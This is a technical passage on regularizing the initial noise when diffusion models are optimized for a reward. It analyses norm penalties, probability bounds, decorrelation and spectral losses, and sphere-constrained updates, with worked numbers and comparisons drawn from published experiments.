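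For ordinary noise, the mean of the entries has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.0078. A mean of 0.1 is 12.8 standard deviations away, and the probability of drawing a mean that high is about 10^−37. Yet the norm penalty for this shift is only 0.41 nats, or 0.004 in the objective after applying ReNO's weight of 0.01.

The penalty depends much more on the direction of a move than on its size. The uniform shift moves z by 12.8. Multiplying every entry by 1.1 moves z the same distance, but directly away from the origin, which adds about 159 nats to the penalty. The penalty is therefore effective against noise vectors that are too long or too short, but does almost nothing to prevent a moderate shift in the mean.

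Even a much larger weight would not correct the mean. The penalty's gradient is a multiple of z, so it can restore the length only by shrinking every entry by the same fraction. In this example, multiplying z by 0.995 brings the length back to 128 and minimizes the penalty, but the mean falls only from 0.1 to 0.0995, which is still 12.7 standard deviations from zero.

Larger moves have the same effect, but more strongly. Suppose the reward pushes z a distance of 64 in a fixed direction at right angles to the starting noise, which lengthens z from 128 to 143. When the penalty shrinks z back to 128, a component of 57 remains in the reward's direction, and the original random part falls from 128 to 114. The penalty has restored the length of z, but z has still drifted along the sphere.

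The length also becomes a less sensitive warning sign as the number of noise entries, d, grows. A move perpendicular to the starting noise must reach a distance of (2d)^(1/4) before the length rises by one standard deviation. This distance is about 13 for Stable Diffusion, 19 for FLUX, and 38 for a video model with a million noise entries.

Such shifts may occur in practice. Eyring and colleagues found that ReNO reduced the average similarity between SD-Turbo's images for the same prompt from 0.770 to 0.712, as measured by the image network DINO over 50 starting draws for each of 110 prompts. They suggest that the images became more varied because the optimization adds structure to the noise and moves it away from its zero mean, but they report no measurements of the mean. If they are right, the norm penalty in their objective could do little to prevent this shift.

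## Testing the mean and covariance of the noise

A uniform shift of 0.1 barely changes the length of z, but it is easy to see in the average of the entries. The probability regularizer measures the mean and covariance of the noise, bounds the probability that true Gaussian noise would deviate as much, and lowers the objective when that probability is small. *Tuning-Free Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as probability-regularized noise optimization, or PRNO. That paper is an earlier version, under a different title, of the one with the ring and the black duck.

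### From one vector to two probabilities

Covariance describes how numbers vary together across many samples, but an optimizer has only one noise vector. Tang and colleagues get around this by cutting z into m subvectors z₁, …, z_m of length k, so that d = m·k. The entries of standard Gaussian noise are independent, so the subvectors amount to m independent draws from a k-dimensional standard Gaussian. Their average should be close to the zero vector, and the average of the products zᵢzᵢᵀ should be close to the k × k identity matrix I. Two numbers measure the deviations:

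M₁(z) = ‖(1/m) Σᵢ zᵢ‖

M₂(z) = ‖(1/m) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ − I‖

By default, k = 2, which splits Stable Diffusion's 16,384 entries into 8,192 pairs. M₁ is then the length of the pairs' mean vector. The matrix of averages inside M₂ has the mean squares of the first and second entries on its diagonal and the mean product of the two entries off the diagonal. M₂ is the most that the pairs' mean square along any direction differs from 1.

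Both numbers are slightly above zero even for perfect noise. To judge whether a value is too large, Tang and colleagues use two concentration inequalities from Martin Wainwright's 2019 textbook on high-dimensional statistics. Such inequalities limit how often an average of independent draws strays far from its expected value:

p₁(M) = min{2 exp(−mM²/(2k)), 1}

p₂(M) = min{2 exp(−mx²/2), 1}, where x = max{√(1 + M) − 1 − √(k/m), 0}

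The probability that Gaussian noise has an M₁ above M is at most p₁(M), and the probability that it has an M₂ above M is at most p₂(M). The cap at 1 is there because no probability exceeds 1. The term √(k/m) in p₂ allows for sampling error and equals 1/64 for 8,192 pairs.

In *Tuning-Free Alignment*, Tang and colleagues print "max" where the cap at 1 requires "min". This must be a misprint. With "max", every bound would be at least 1, so the near-zero values they report could not occur. The bound would also equal 1 for all sufficiently atypical noise, so the penalty would have no gradient where it is needed.

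### Applying the bounds

For the uniform shift of 0.1, the average pair is (0.1, 0.1), so M₁ is 0.1 × √2, or 0.141. The exponent mM₁²/(2k) is 8,192 × 0.02/4 = 40.96, and p₁ is about 3 × 10^−18. The shift adds only 0.02 to M₂, and p₂ stays at 1 until M₂ exceeds about 0.058, so only the test of the mean detects the shift.

The next table compares this case with three others for d = 16,384 and k = 2. The figures leave out the small random variation of an ordinary draw.

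| Noise vector | Norm penalty above its minimum (nats) | p₁ | p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry raised by 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 × 10^−18 | 1 |
| Every entry multiplied by 1.1 | 159 | 1 | 4 × 10^−13 |
| Every entry multiplied by 0.8, then raised by 0.6 | 0 | 10^−640 | 10^−40 |
| All entries zero | infinite | 1 | 10^−282 |

The noise in the third row has exactly the right length, so the norm penalty has no effect on it, but both bounds are very small. The two bounds also complement each other, because scaling the noise changes its mean square but leaves its mean at zero.

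These values are upper bounds, and p₁ is a loose one. For k = 2, the exact probability of an M₁ at least this large is exp(−mM₁²/2), or about 3 × 10^−36 for the uniform shift, while the bound has the same form with half the exponent. The covariance bound is also loose. If only the length is wrong, p₂ typically stays at 1 for lengths between about 125 and 131, whereas the norm penalty rises as soon as the length leaves its optimum.

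The more important difference from the norm penalty is the direction of the correction. Once p₁ is below its cap, the gradient of log p₁ with respect to each subvector is −1/k times the average subvector. For a uniform shift a, every entry receives the same push of −a/k, so the mean moves back toward zero while the differences between entries stay the same, which rescaling z cannot do. The gradient of log p₂ acts along the direction in which the mean square is most wrong. It shrinks each subvector's component along that direction if the mean square is too large and stretches it if too small.

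### Shuffling the entries

A single way of cutting z tests only one set of pairs. The order of the entries doesn't affect the probability of standard Gaussian noise, so a shuffled copy is just as likely as the original. Tang and colleagues therefore apply the bounds to many random permutations Πz and maximize

r(G(z)) + γ · E_Π[log p₁(M₁(Πz)) + log p₂(M₂(Πz))]

Here E_Π is the average over permutations, which Hwang and colleagues estimate from 100 random permutations at each step, and γ is the weight of the regularizer. They describe the method as aligning the empirical covariance with the identity, but shuffling also scatters any spatial pattern in the noise, which makes the pattern hard to detect.

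The logarithm turns a tiny probability into a penalty of manageable size. With γ = 1, the uniform shift of 0.1 lowers the objective by about 40, compared with 0.004 for the norm penalty at ReNO's weight. The mean can still drift if the reward is steep enough. If the reward has the same upward slope g in every entry, then under plain gradient ascent the gradients of the reward and the log p₁ term balance at a shift of a = kg/γ, so reducing γ tenfold lets the mean drift ten times as far.

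To monitor a run, Tang and colleagues use a related quantity, the indicator P(z). It is the smallest value that either bound takes over q permutations:

P(z) = min over i = 1, …, q of {p₁(M₁(Πᵢz)), p₂(M₂(Πᵢz))}

Tang and colleagues set q to 100. Taking the minimum works well for detection, because a single very improbable arrangement is enough reason to suspect z. It works less well for optimization, because the gradient would come from one bound on one permutation, and the permutation with the lowest bound can change from step to step. Averaging the logarithms gives a smoother objective, which is the reason they give for using an average in optimization.

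P(z) is the smallest of 200 numbers, not the probability of drawing z. The smallest is usually well below the average, so even good noise seldom scores 1. By the formulas above, an ordinary draw of Stable Diffusion's size typically has a P(z) of about 0.3, whereas a value close to zero is a warning sign that the noise may not be Gaussian.

P(z) is the indicator that fell to near zero for points outside the ring, and by about step 20 for the black duck. Tang and colleagues also computed it for the two artificial noise vectors that gave poor images. It was close to zero for the all-zero vector, as the table above would suggest, and low for noise made of four copies of the same random numbers. The second result is harder to explain. With k = 2, a random permutation pairs two copies of the same number only about 1.5 times on average, however many entries z has, so the covariance hardly changes.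 Repetition doubles the usual spread of the mean, because only a quarter of the entries are independent. This can lower P(z), but not reliably.

### Subvector length and penalty weight

Tang and colleagues tested subvectors of length k = 1, 2, 10 and 100 by optimizing images for darkness with prompts that asked for white animals. They judged the results by the reward and by how well the images still matched the prompts. Lengths 2 and 10 worked better than length 1, and length 100 was a poor choice.

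With k = 1, M₁ is just the absolute value of the mean, and M₂ depends only on the length of z, so neither measures how entries vary together. Tang and colleagues give this as the reason for the weaker result. Long subvectors have the opposite problem. Fewer of them are available to average over, and the bounds become less precise. For a uniform shift a, the exponent in p₁ is da²/(2k), so it shrinks in proportion to k. For d = 16,384 and a shift of 0.1, this gives:

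| Subvector length k | Number of subvectors m | p₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 5 × 10^−36 |
| 2 | 8,192 | 3 × 10^−18 |
| 10 | about 1,640 | 6 × 10^−4 |
| 100 | about 164 | 0.9 |

With k = 100, the bound would barely change for a shift that almost never occurs in Gaussian noise. With the roughly 836,000 noise entries of the 50-step sampler, the exponents are 51 times larger for every k, and much smaller shifts noticeably change the bounds. With k = 2, raising every entry by 0.01 gives a p₁ of about 2 × 10^−9. The optimizer could produce this shift in roughly one step if all the gradients had the same sign.

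The number of permutations had little effect once it was large enough. The weight γ mattered more. A higher value kept images closer to the prompt but slowed the rise in reward. Tang and colleagues recommend tuning γ for each reward and prompt with a few samples and a few optimization steps. This is practical, but a short trial may not reveal damage that appears later in a long run.

### Colors that contradict the prompt

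In their main test of the regularizer, Tang and colleagues extended the black-duck experiment to other black animals, and to white animals with darkness as the reward. They ran it with and without the regularizer, at γ = 1, and averaged the results over 1,000 random seeds. As a check, they measured the CLIP score between each image and its prompt.

The regularizer slightly slowed the rise in reward, and the images matched their prompts much better throughout the run. Slower optimization could explain some of this improvement, because an image that has changed less is usually less damaged. To separate the two effects, Tang and colleagues compared images with almost the same reward. For the prompts "black rabbit" and "white chicken", the animals in the unregularized images were more likely to be the wrong color.

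They conclude that early stopping can't fully reproduce the effect of the regularizer. The matched images are only a few chosen examples, but the conclusion is plausible because the regularizer changes the path, while early stopping only selects an earlier point on the original one. For example, an image can become brighter because its background gets paler, while a black rabbit in it stays black.

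P(z) tended to be high when the CLIP score was high. Tang and colleagues take this as further evidence that P(z) is a good indicator of damage, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. In an unregularized run, both fall as the optimization continues, so they would be correlated even if atypical noise did not cause the damage. In a regularized run, the objective directly raises the bounds from which P(z) is computed, so a high P(z) shows only that the optimizer succeeded in raising them. The CLIP score is a better test because the optimizer never used it.

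### Rewards learned from people

The effect was smaller for rewards that don't oppose the prompt. Tang and colleagues optimized the Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and PickScore one at a time and used the other two as held-out rewards. They lowered γ to 0.1 because they found these rewards less prone to out-of-distribution reward hacking. This fits the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, where they write that plain noise optimization "occasionally suffers" from the problem.

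The regularizer kept P(z) stable and improved the held-out rewards relative to unregularized runs. The effect was clearest in runs that optimized the Aesthetic Score, which rose about as fast with the regularizer as without it, while HPSv2 and PickScore no longer declined. These two held-out rewards are a useful check because they take the prompt into account and the Aesthetic Score does not. Runs that optimize HPSv2 or PickScore provide weaker evidence, since the two rewards may share errors. Preventing a decline in the held-out rewards is also a smaller achievement than increasing them.

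Tang and colleagues left the regularizer out of another set of experiments, which used rewards that give a score but no gradient. One reward was the image's JPEG file size. Another was the Aesthetic Score, which they treated as if a company offered it only through an online service. In both cases, they estimated the reward's gradient from small random changes and then backpropagated through the generator as usual.

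Adding random noise directly to the image worked poorly for the Aesthetic Score. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's inability to judge anything but proper images. Changing z slightly and scoring the resulting images worked much faster and reached higher rewards.

### Reward by time budget

Tang and colleagues also compare regularized noise optimization with other ways of raising a reward. Loss-guided diffusion (LGD) adds a reward gradient during sampling. SPIN, DDPO and AlignProp instead fine-tune the generator. SPIN uses self-play on a fixed set of preferences, DDPO uses reinforcement learning, and AlignProp backpropagates the reward into the network's weights. All the methods aim to improve on ordinary samples from Stable Diffusion v1.5.

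| Method | GPU time | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 2 s per image | 5.37 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
| LGD, 10 samples per gradient estimate | not stated | 5.34 | 0.276 | 21.01 |
| SPIN | about 20 h of training | 6.25 | 0.276 | 22.00 |
| DDPO | about 56 h of training | 7.18 | 0.287 | not reported |
| AlignProp | about 12 h of training | 8.94 | 0.330 | not reported |
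| Regularized noise optimization | 1 min per image | 5.75 | 0.285 | 21.25 |
| | 3 min per image | 7.20 | 0.303 | 23.17 |
| | 5 min per image | 8.59 | 0.324 | 25.13 |
| | 10 min per image | 10.68 | 0.354 | 25.16 |

Tang and colleagues say their method easily outperforms fine-tuning. This is true for SPIN and DDPO after three minutes per image, but AlignProp still has a higher Aesthetic Score and HPSv2 after five minutes, and only the ten-minute run beats it. Fine-tuning happens once, while noise optimization starts again for every image. AlignProp's 12 hours of training equal the time needed to optimize 144 images for five minutes each. Noise optimization therefore makes more sense for a few images, or for a reward that changes often. Tang and colleagues took the fine-tuning results from the original papers and did not rerun those methods under the same conditions.

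The table doesn't isolate the effect of the regularizer, because every noise-optimization row includes it. Keeping the best of many ordinary images reached an Aesthetic Score of 6.53, but comparing against that baseline changes both the search method and the regularizer. The table also contains only rewards that the optimizer was free to maximize, with no held-out measure of image quality.

The ten-minute run's Aesthetic Score of 10.68 calls for caution, because the score is based on people's ratings from 1 to 10, and no real picture could average more than 10. At least part of the gain must come from errors in the predictor, even though the regularizer was active. *MIRA* later argued that constraints of this kind are insufficient because, as it states in a formal proposition, closeness in the space of noise vectors does not imply closeness in the distribution of images.

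## Removing spatial patterns with decorrelation and frequency penalties

The probability regularizer shuffles the entries of z before testing them, so it has trouble detecting noise whose only fault is the arrangement of its entries. An extreme example is a checkerboard of 16,384 entries alternating between +1 and −1. It has a length of 128, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but it looks nothing like noise because any one entry determines all the others. When the unshuffled checkerboard is split into horizontal pairs, the product within every pair is −1, and the covariance bound p₂ falls to about 10^−282. After a random shuffle, about half the pairs match and half differ, so their products nearly cancel and both bounds usually return to 1.

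A penalty has to use the positions of the entries to detect such a pattern. Decorrelation losses compare entries with their neighbors, and frequency penalties measure the noise's energy at different wavelengths.

### Comparing neighboring entries

A basic decorrelation loss multiplies each entry by its neighbor and averages the products. The average is close to 0 for independent noise and −1 for the checkerboard.

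*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) used such a loss with StyleGAN2, an image generator that predates diffusion models and takes a separate noise map at each layer. The researchers optimized these maps, along with the generator's main input, to reproduce a given picture. When they fixed only the mean and variance of each map, the optimizer hid parts of the picture in the noise. They prevented this by adding a penalty for each map n:

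(average of n(x, y) · n(x−1, y))² + (average of n(x, y) · n(x, y−1))²

They also applied the penalty to smaller copies of each map, down to 8 × 8 entries. Each copy averages 2 × 2 blocks of the previous one and doubles the result, which keeps the variance of independent noise at 1. In the smallest copy of a 64 × 64 map, each entry represents a block of 8 × 8 original entries, so comparing neighboring entries also detects broad patterns. The checkerboard has a penalty of 2 at full size and none in the smaller copies, because its 2 × 2 blocks average to zero.

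In *Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation* (2023), Parmar, Singh and colleagues adapted the loss for editing photographs with Stable Diffusion. Their method, pix2pix-zero, first runs the deterministic sampler backward from a photograph to noise. They found that the noise predicted along the way often had correlated entries, which made the photograph harder to edit. *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) describes a similar fault in the final noise, which keeps a visible low-frequency trace of the source image. Across 2,000 inverted noise maps, the variance was concentrated in a few components, especially for source images with less fine detail.

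Parmar and colleagues compared entries at a new random distance in each iteration, rather than always comparing direct neighbors, so that the loss could reach distant entries quickly. They also replaced the strict reset to mean 0 and variance 1 with a softer penalty because the reset made denoising diverge. According to *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026), their experiments used five gradient iterations at each sampling step.

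*Optimizing Diffusion Noise Can Serve As Universal Motion Priors* (2023) measured the effect of adding a decorrelation loss to noise optimization. The researchers used a diffusion model of human movement to clean up 300 recordings with small random errors in the joint positions. They optimized random noise for 500 steps, which tended to make the noise in neighboring frames similar. The decorrelation loss penalized this similarity at the original frame rate and at several lower ones.

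| Motion | Foot skating ratio | Jitter | Joint position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimized without decorrelation | 0.10 | 0.40 | 6.8 cm |
| Optimized with decorrelation | 0.07 | 0.33 | 8.7 cm |

The loss reduced foot skating, the share of frames in which a foot slides along the ground. It also reduced jitter, which the researchers count as an improvement, although the motion was already smoother than the real recordings. The loss increased the position error, but running 700 steps lowered that error to 7.2 cm without increasing foot skating.

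Without the squares in the StyleGAN2 penalty, a negative correlation would lower the loss instead of raising it. The printed formula for the motion loss has no squares, so noise that flips its sign from one frame to the next would get a lower loss than independent noise. Parmar and colleagues describe their loss as a sum of squares, but their printed formula also omits the squares.

### Moments of the entries

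Hwang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) combine a test of the values in z with a test of its frequencies. The test of values uses moments, which are averages of powers of the entries. For a standard Gaussian, every odd moment is 0, and the even moments are 1, 3, 15, 105 and so on. No other distribution has all the same moments.

The loss for the nth moment is

L_n = | |(1/d) Σᵢ zᵢⁿ|^(1/n) − μ_n^(1/n) |

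Here μ_n is the Gaussian value of the nth moment, and the nth root puts all the moments on the same scale. L₁ is the absolute value of the mean. L₂ is the difference between 1 and the root mean square of the entries, ‖z‖/√d.

Hwang and colleagues use these losses to explain three simpler penalties. The norm penalty is lowest when ‖z‖² = d − 1, or when the mean square is 1 − 1/d. For large d this is practically the condition L₂ = 0. The KL penalty, which comes from a common way of training image encoders, treats the entries as a Gaussian with mean m and variance s² and measures its divergence from the standard one:

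½ (m² + s² − log s² − 1)

It is zero only when m = 0 and s² = 1, so it corresponds to L₁ and L₂ together. It is much more sensitive to a uniform shift than the norm penalty. Raising every entry by 0.1 adds 0.005 to it, or 82 nats over all 16,384 entries, compared with 0.4 nats for the norm penalty.

The kurtosis penalty rescales the entries to mean 0 and variance 1, then compares their average fourth power with 3, the Gaussian value. This penalty is small whenever L₁, L₂ and L₄ are all small, and without the rescaling it would have the same minimum as L₄.

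These correspondences describe where the penalties are lowest, but the penalties can rise at very different rates. For FLUX noise, which has 65,536 entries, increasing the length from 256 to 260 adds about 16 nats to the norm penalty but only 0.016 to L₂. None of the moment losses depends on the order of the entries, so even matching every moment would not remove a spatial pattern.

### The spectrum of Gaussian noise

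To detect patterns, Hwang and colleagues arrange the entries in a single row and apply a discrete Fourier transform, which writes the row as a sum of waves:

ẑ_k = Σₙ zₙ e^(−2πikn/d)

Each ẑ_k is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of the wave that completes k cycles along the row. For independent Gaussian entries, the real and imaginary parts are independent Gaussian numbers with variance d/2. The scaled magnitude r_k = |ẑ_k|/√d then has the density

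p(r) = 2r e^(−r²)

This density peaks at 1/√2, or 0.707. Its mean is √π/2, or 0.886, and its standard deviation is 0.463. It doesn't apply at k = 0 and k = d/2, because the coefficients there are real. The magnitude at k = 0 is √d times the absolute value of the mean of z, so a uniform shift in z appears there.

The decorrelation losses use products of the form zₙ · zₙ₊ₛ, where s is the distance between two values in the row. Let C(s) be the sum of these products along the row, wrapping around from its end to its start. The power spectrum, |ẑ_k|², is the Fourier transform of C, so if the spectrum is flat, C(s) is zero at every distance except s = 0. One transform therefore tests all distances at once, whereas the StyleGAN2 loss tests direct neighbors at a few scales.

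Hwang and colleagues use this relation to connect their loss to the probability regularizer. If the entries are uncorrelated at every distance, the covariance of any set of short subvectors should be close to the identity matrix, which is the condition the regularizer tests.

### Groups of sixteen frequencies

Hwang and colleagues reject a penalty that sums the negative log-likelihoods of all the magnitudes, because it would pull every magnitude toward the same value. A frequency with magnitude r would contribute r² − log(2r), which is lowest at r = 0.707, but the magnitudes of real Gaussian noise vary widely.

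The same approach works for the length of z because the length hardly varies, so the most likely length is also a typical one. A single Fourier magnitude varies much more, with a standard deviation of about half its mean, so a vector with every magnitude at its most likely value is very unusual. Its variance is also wrong, because the average of r_k² equals the mean square of the entries. Setting every r_k to 0.707 would halve that mean square and shorten FLUX noise from a length of 256 to 181.

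Hwang and colleagues instead average the magnitudes in random groups of 16 and compare each average with a target:

L_power = average over groups B of | (1/16) Σ_{k∈B} r_k − 0.875 |

The average of 16 magnitudes has a standard deviation of only 0.116, so a group's average can be close to the target while the individual magnitudes still differ. The target of 0.875 approximates the exact mean of 0.886. If the optimizer met this target by weakening all frequencies equally, the noise would lose about 2.5% of its energy, but L₂ counteracts this.

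Grouping weakens the pull toward a flat spectrum but doesn't remove it. A frequency one standard deviation too strong raises the average of every group it joins. By the formula, the loss pushes it down in about 64% of random groupings, compared with about 44% for a frequency one standard deviation too weak. A completely flat spectrum at 0.875 has an L_power of zero, while an ordinary Gaussian draw scores about 0.093.

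The full loss is

L₁ + L₂ + 25 · L_power

Hwang and colleagues leave out higher moments because the first two and the spectrum were enough in practice. When they optimize a reward, they rescale the penalty's gradient to the size of the reward's gradient and use a coefficient of 2 for every penalty they compare. The size of the reward gradient therefore determines how strongly the penalty acts, even when the noise is already close to Gaussian. The probability regularizer, by contrast, has no gradient once its bounds reach 1.

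The fast Fourier transform computes all the magnitudes in a number of operations proportional to d log d. For FLUX, d log₂ d is about one million, while d² is more than four billion. The probability regularizer needs about dk operations per permutation for subvectors of length k. With k = 4, the default in the released code that Hwang and colleagues ran, this is about 260,000, so one permutation takes fewer operations than one Fourier transform. But Tang and colleagues draw 100 permutations at each step, which brings the total to about 26 million. Hwang and colleagues saw no significant slowdown compared with the simpler penalties.

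### The checkerboard test

To compare the penalties without a reward, Hwang and colleagues started from a checkerboard and optimized each penalty alone. They then gave the resulting noise to FLUX with the prompt "A guitar".

| Penalty | Resulting noise and image |
|---|---|
| KL, kurtosis, norm | Values closer to Gaussian, but a strong checkerboard after 10,000 steps |
| Probability regularizer | Better values and spectrum, but visible structure and unnatural textures |
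| Moments and power spectrum | Noise without visible structure and a clean image, in about one-fiftieth of the regularizer's time |

The three simpler penalties failed because their formulas ignore the positions of the entries. The KL and norm penalties would not change an exact checkerboard of +1 and −1, because its mean, variance and length already match their targets. Both penalties brought the values closer to Gaussian, so the starting pattern probably had a different scale or some added noise.

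The test used one prompt and one perfectly regular pattern, which is much easier to detect than the faint structure that optimizing a reward adds to ordinary noise. It also measured only how well a penalty repairs bad noise when no reward is being optimized at the same time.

### Why random shuffling can still break up a pattern

Like Tang and colleagues, Hwang and colleagues apply their loss to randomly shuffled copies of z. This makes the checkerboard result puzzling, because shuffling destroys the pattern before the Fourier transform is applied. Neither paper discusses this problem, but we can work out the consequences from the definitions.

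Let L̄(z) be a penalty L averaged over all permutations Π of the entries:

L̄(z) = E_Π[L(Πz)]

For any fixed rearrangement Q, L̄(Qz) = L̄(z), because shuffling Qz produces the same orderings as shuffling z, each equally often. The averaged penalty therefore depends only on which values z contains, not on their positions. This holds for both the probability regularizer and the moment and power-spectrum loss. For example, sorting a Gaussian draw from lowest to highest turns it into a smooth ramp without changing either averaged penalty.

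The average power spectrum shows how much information shuffling removes. At every frequency except k = 0, the average over all permutations is

E_Π[|ẑ_k|²/d] = s² · d/(d − 1)

Here s² is the variance of the entries. The right-hand side doesn't depend on k, so the average spectrum is flat for every vector, including the checkerboard. The average power at these frequencies depends only on the variance.

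An optimizer that followed the exact average would never break up a checkerboard, because entries with equal values would receive equal gradients. The values might change, but all the +1 entries would move together, as would all the −1 entries.

With a single random permutation, two entries with the value +1 land in different places in the shuffled row and receive different gradients, which change again with the next permutation. Averaged over permutations, these gradients preserve the pattern, but their random differences from the average act like noise added to z. L₂ keeps the length of z near √d, so the accumulating noise gradually replaces the pattern.

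Suppose that each step adds a random move of length δ, unrelated to the pattern, and that z then returns to length √d. After K steps, the remaining fraction of the pattern is about

exp(−Kδ²/(2d))

For FLUX, reducing the pattern to a tenth of its strength in 10,000 steps would take random moves with a length of about 5.5 per step, or 2% of the length of z. Hwang and colleagues don't state how many permutations they draw at each step, but this kind of mixing would explain how a shuffled loss turned the checkerboard into noise.

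Averaging 100 permutations makes the random part of the gradient ten times smaller, so the same mixing takes 100 times as many steps unless the program rescales the gradient. This may contribute to the probability regularizer's slow progress in the checkerboard test. For a shuffled checkerboard of +1 and −1, the regularizer's bounds are also usually at their cap, where the gradient is zero. The partial improvement that Hwang and colleagues observed must therefore depend on an inexact starting pattern or on code details missing from the formula.

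Mixing is less suited to counteracting a reward, because its random moves add up more slowly than the reward's steady pushes toward one pattern and do not specifically oppose that pattern. A more direct remedy would be to apply the power-spectrum loss to the noise in its original order as well as to shuffled copies, which would raise L_power for the checkerboard from 0.093 to about 0.88.

*What Is It Like to Be a Noise?* (Chang, Lascheit and colleagues, 2026) also addresses spatial structure, proposing a regularizer that matches the local statistics of the noise to those of a typical Gaussian draw.

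### A low loss does not certify Gaussian noise

Hwang and colleagues caution that their loss does not reliably measure how Gaussian a noise vector is, and that a low value does not guarantee Gaussian noise. An extreme case is a vector with 224 in one entry and zeros in the other 65,535. A single spike contains every frequency in equal strength, so each r_k is 224/256, which equals the target of 0.875. Shuffling moves the spike but leaves its spectrum flat. The table compares typical values for this vector, an ordinary draw and an exact checkerboard.

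| Quantity, for d = 65,536 | Ordinary draw | Checkerboard | Single spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 0.003 | 0 | 0.003 |
| L₂ | 0.002 | 0 | 0.125 |
| L_power, original order | 0.093 | 0.88 | 0 |
| L_power, shuffled | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0 |
| Full loss, shuffled | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.13 |
| L₄, not part of the loss | 0.003 | 0.32 | 12.7 |

The spike has a much lower loss than Gaussian noise because the loss is lower for spectra flatter than chance would produce. In a corollary in the appendix, Hwang and colleagues argue that reducing L₁ + L_power brings the probability regularizer's two bounds toward 1. The spike is a counterexample, since its L₁ + L_power is only 0.003 but its covariance bound with k = 4 is below 10^−1900. Their proof assumes that the magnitudes follow the full Gaussian distribution, but the loss constrains only group averages.

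The example rules out using the loss to certify that noise is typical, such as when deciding which of two optimized noise vectors is more typical. It doesn't show that the loss fails as a penalty, because an optimizer that starts from ordinary noise is unlikely to arrive at a single spike. Adding L₄ would detect both the spike and the checkerboard's two-valued entries, but a sorted Gaussian draw would still pass every shuffled test.

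## Updates and parameterizations that keep noise on the shell

A steep enough rise in reward can outweigh any penalty on atypical noise. Building a restriction into the update instead ensures that no step can violate it, whatever the reward. Most such methods fix the length of z, but this alone still allows any spatial pattern. Some also restrict the directions in which z can move.

### Rescaling after every step

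To fix the length, a program can take an ordinary gradient step and then stretch or shrink the result to a chosen length r:

z ← r · z/‖z‖

Fixing the input's length is an older idea than noise optimization for diffusion models. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) used it to sharpen low-resolution photographs of faces. The method searched the inputs of StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2, for one that generated a face matching the photograph when shrunk to the same size. A log-likelihood penalty would have pulled the input toward zero, so PULSE confined the search to the sphere of radius √d. The search took 100 gradient steps, or about five seconds, per image.

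Forty people gave the results an average rating of 3.60 out of 5, compared with 3.74 for real photographs and 2.92 for the best earlier method. The earlier methods used different networks, so the ratings do not isolate the effect of the sphere. Menon and colleagues claim that the constraint ensures realistic outputs, but in one of their examples, the search added a messy patch to the person's hair to match two dark pixels in the photograph.

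Wallace and colleagues brought rescaling to diffusion models in DOODL. After each update, they average the sampler's two coupled copies of the noise and rescale the result to the length of the initial draw. (Their text describes this step, but their printed algorithm omits it.) They also limit each entry of the gradient to 0.001 and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry. With momentum of 0.9, the reward can move z by at most about 1.3 per step, which is also the typical length of the added random noise. Because the steps are small, rescaling has little to correct after each one.

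Fixing the length discards almost none of the variety in Gaussian noise. The direction of a Gaussian draw is uniformly random and independent of its length, so rescaling doesn't affect it. For d = 16,384, rescaling moves a typical draw by about 0.6, whereas two independent draws are about 181 apart. The distribution of single entries barely changes either, with an average fourth power of 3d/(d + 2), or 2.9996, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. The fixed length r can be either √d or the length of the initial draw, with no practical difference.

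Low-dimensional examples can give a different impression of rescaling, because fixing the length of the noise in two dimensions leaves only a circle, which excludes much of the distribution that the samples should cover. When Chang and Ye (2026) tested rescaling in two dimensions in *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment*, the samples gathered in only some of the high-reward regions.

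### Moving along the sphere

A gradient step usually points partly outward or inward, and rescaling afterward undoes that part. A program can instead remove it beforehand. Let g be the reward gradient at z, and let r be the length of z. Subtracting the component of g along z leaves the tangent gradient, which points along the surface of the sphere:

g_T = g − (g · z/r²) z

A straight step along g_T would still leave the sphere slightly, because the surface curves away. The exponential map follows the curve instead. For a tangent step v = η g_T, it gives

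Exp_z(v) = cos(‖v‖/r) z + r sin(‖v‖/r) v/‖v‖

The rotation angle in radians is θ = ‖v‖/r. Since z and v are perpendicular, the squared length of the result is r² cos² θ + r² sin² θ = r².

For example, take z = (3, 4), which has length 5, and g = (0, 5). The product g · z is 20, so g_T = (0, 5) − 0.8 · (3, 4) = (−2.4, 1.8), which has length 3. With η = 0.5, the step v has length 1.5 and the angle is 0.3 radians, or about 17°. The new point is

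0.955 · (3, 4) + 5 · 0.296 · (−0.8, 0.6) ≈ (1.68, 4.71)

Its length is again 5. Plain ascent with the same η would give (3, 6.5), which rescales to (2.10, 4.54), a rotation of only 12°.

In high dimensions the gap is usually much smaller, because most directions are almost perpendicular to z. For a perpendicular step of length s, the exponential map rotates z by s/r and rescaling rotates it by arctan(s/r). With r = 128 and s = 10, the two results are 0.02 apart. Even at s = 64, the rotations are 29° and 27°.

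An experiment by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models*, agrees with this. Their method, ZeNO, estimates the direction of each update from the rewards of randomly perturbed noise vectors, so it needs no gradients. They used it to raise PickScore on SDXL-Turbo, a one-step generator, with the same number of reward evaluations for every version:

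| Update | PickScore |
|---|---|
| Random walk that ignores the reward | 21.65 |
| ZeNO with no constraint on length | 23.01 |
| ZeNO with tangent steps and the exponential map | 23.40 |
| ZeNO with rescaling to √d | 23.43 |

Holding the noise's length constant raised the score by about 0.4, and the method used to do so made little difference. The comparison includes no held-out reward, so it is unclear whether the images also improved.

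Neither version limits drift along the sphere. A vector whose entries all equal 1 has length 128, and so does the checkerboard. Rotating an ordinary draw by 30° toward the all-ones vector raises the mean of its entries from about 0 to 0.5, or 64 standard deviations of that mean, without changing its length. In this respect, a fixed length is the limiting case of a norm penalty as its weight grows.

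### Holding the high frequencies still

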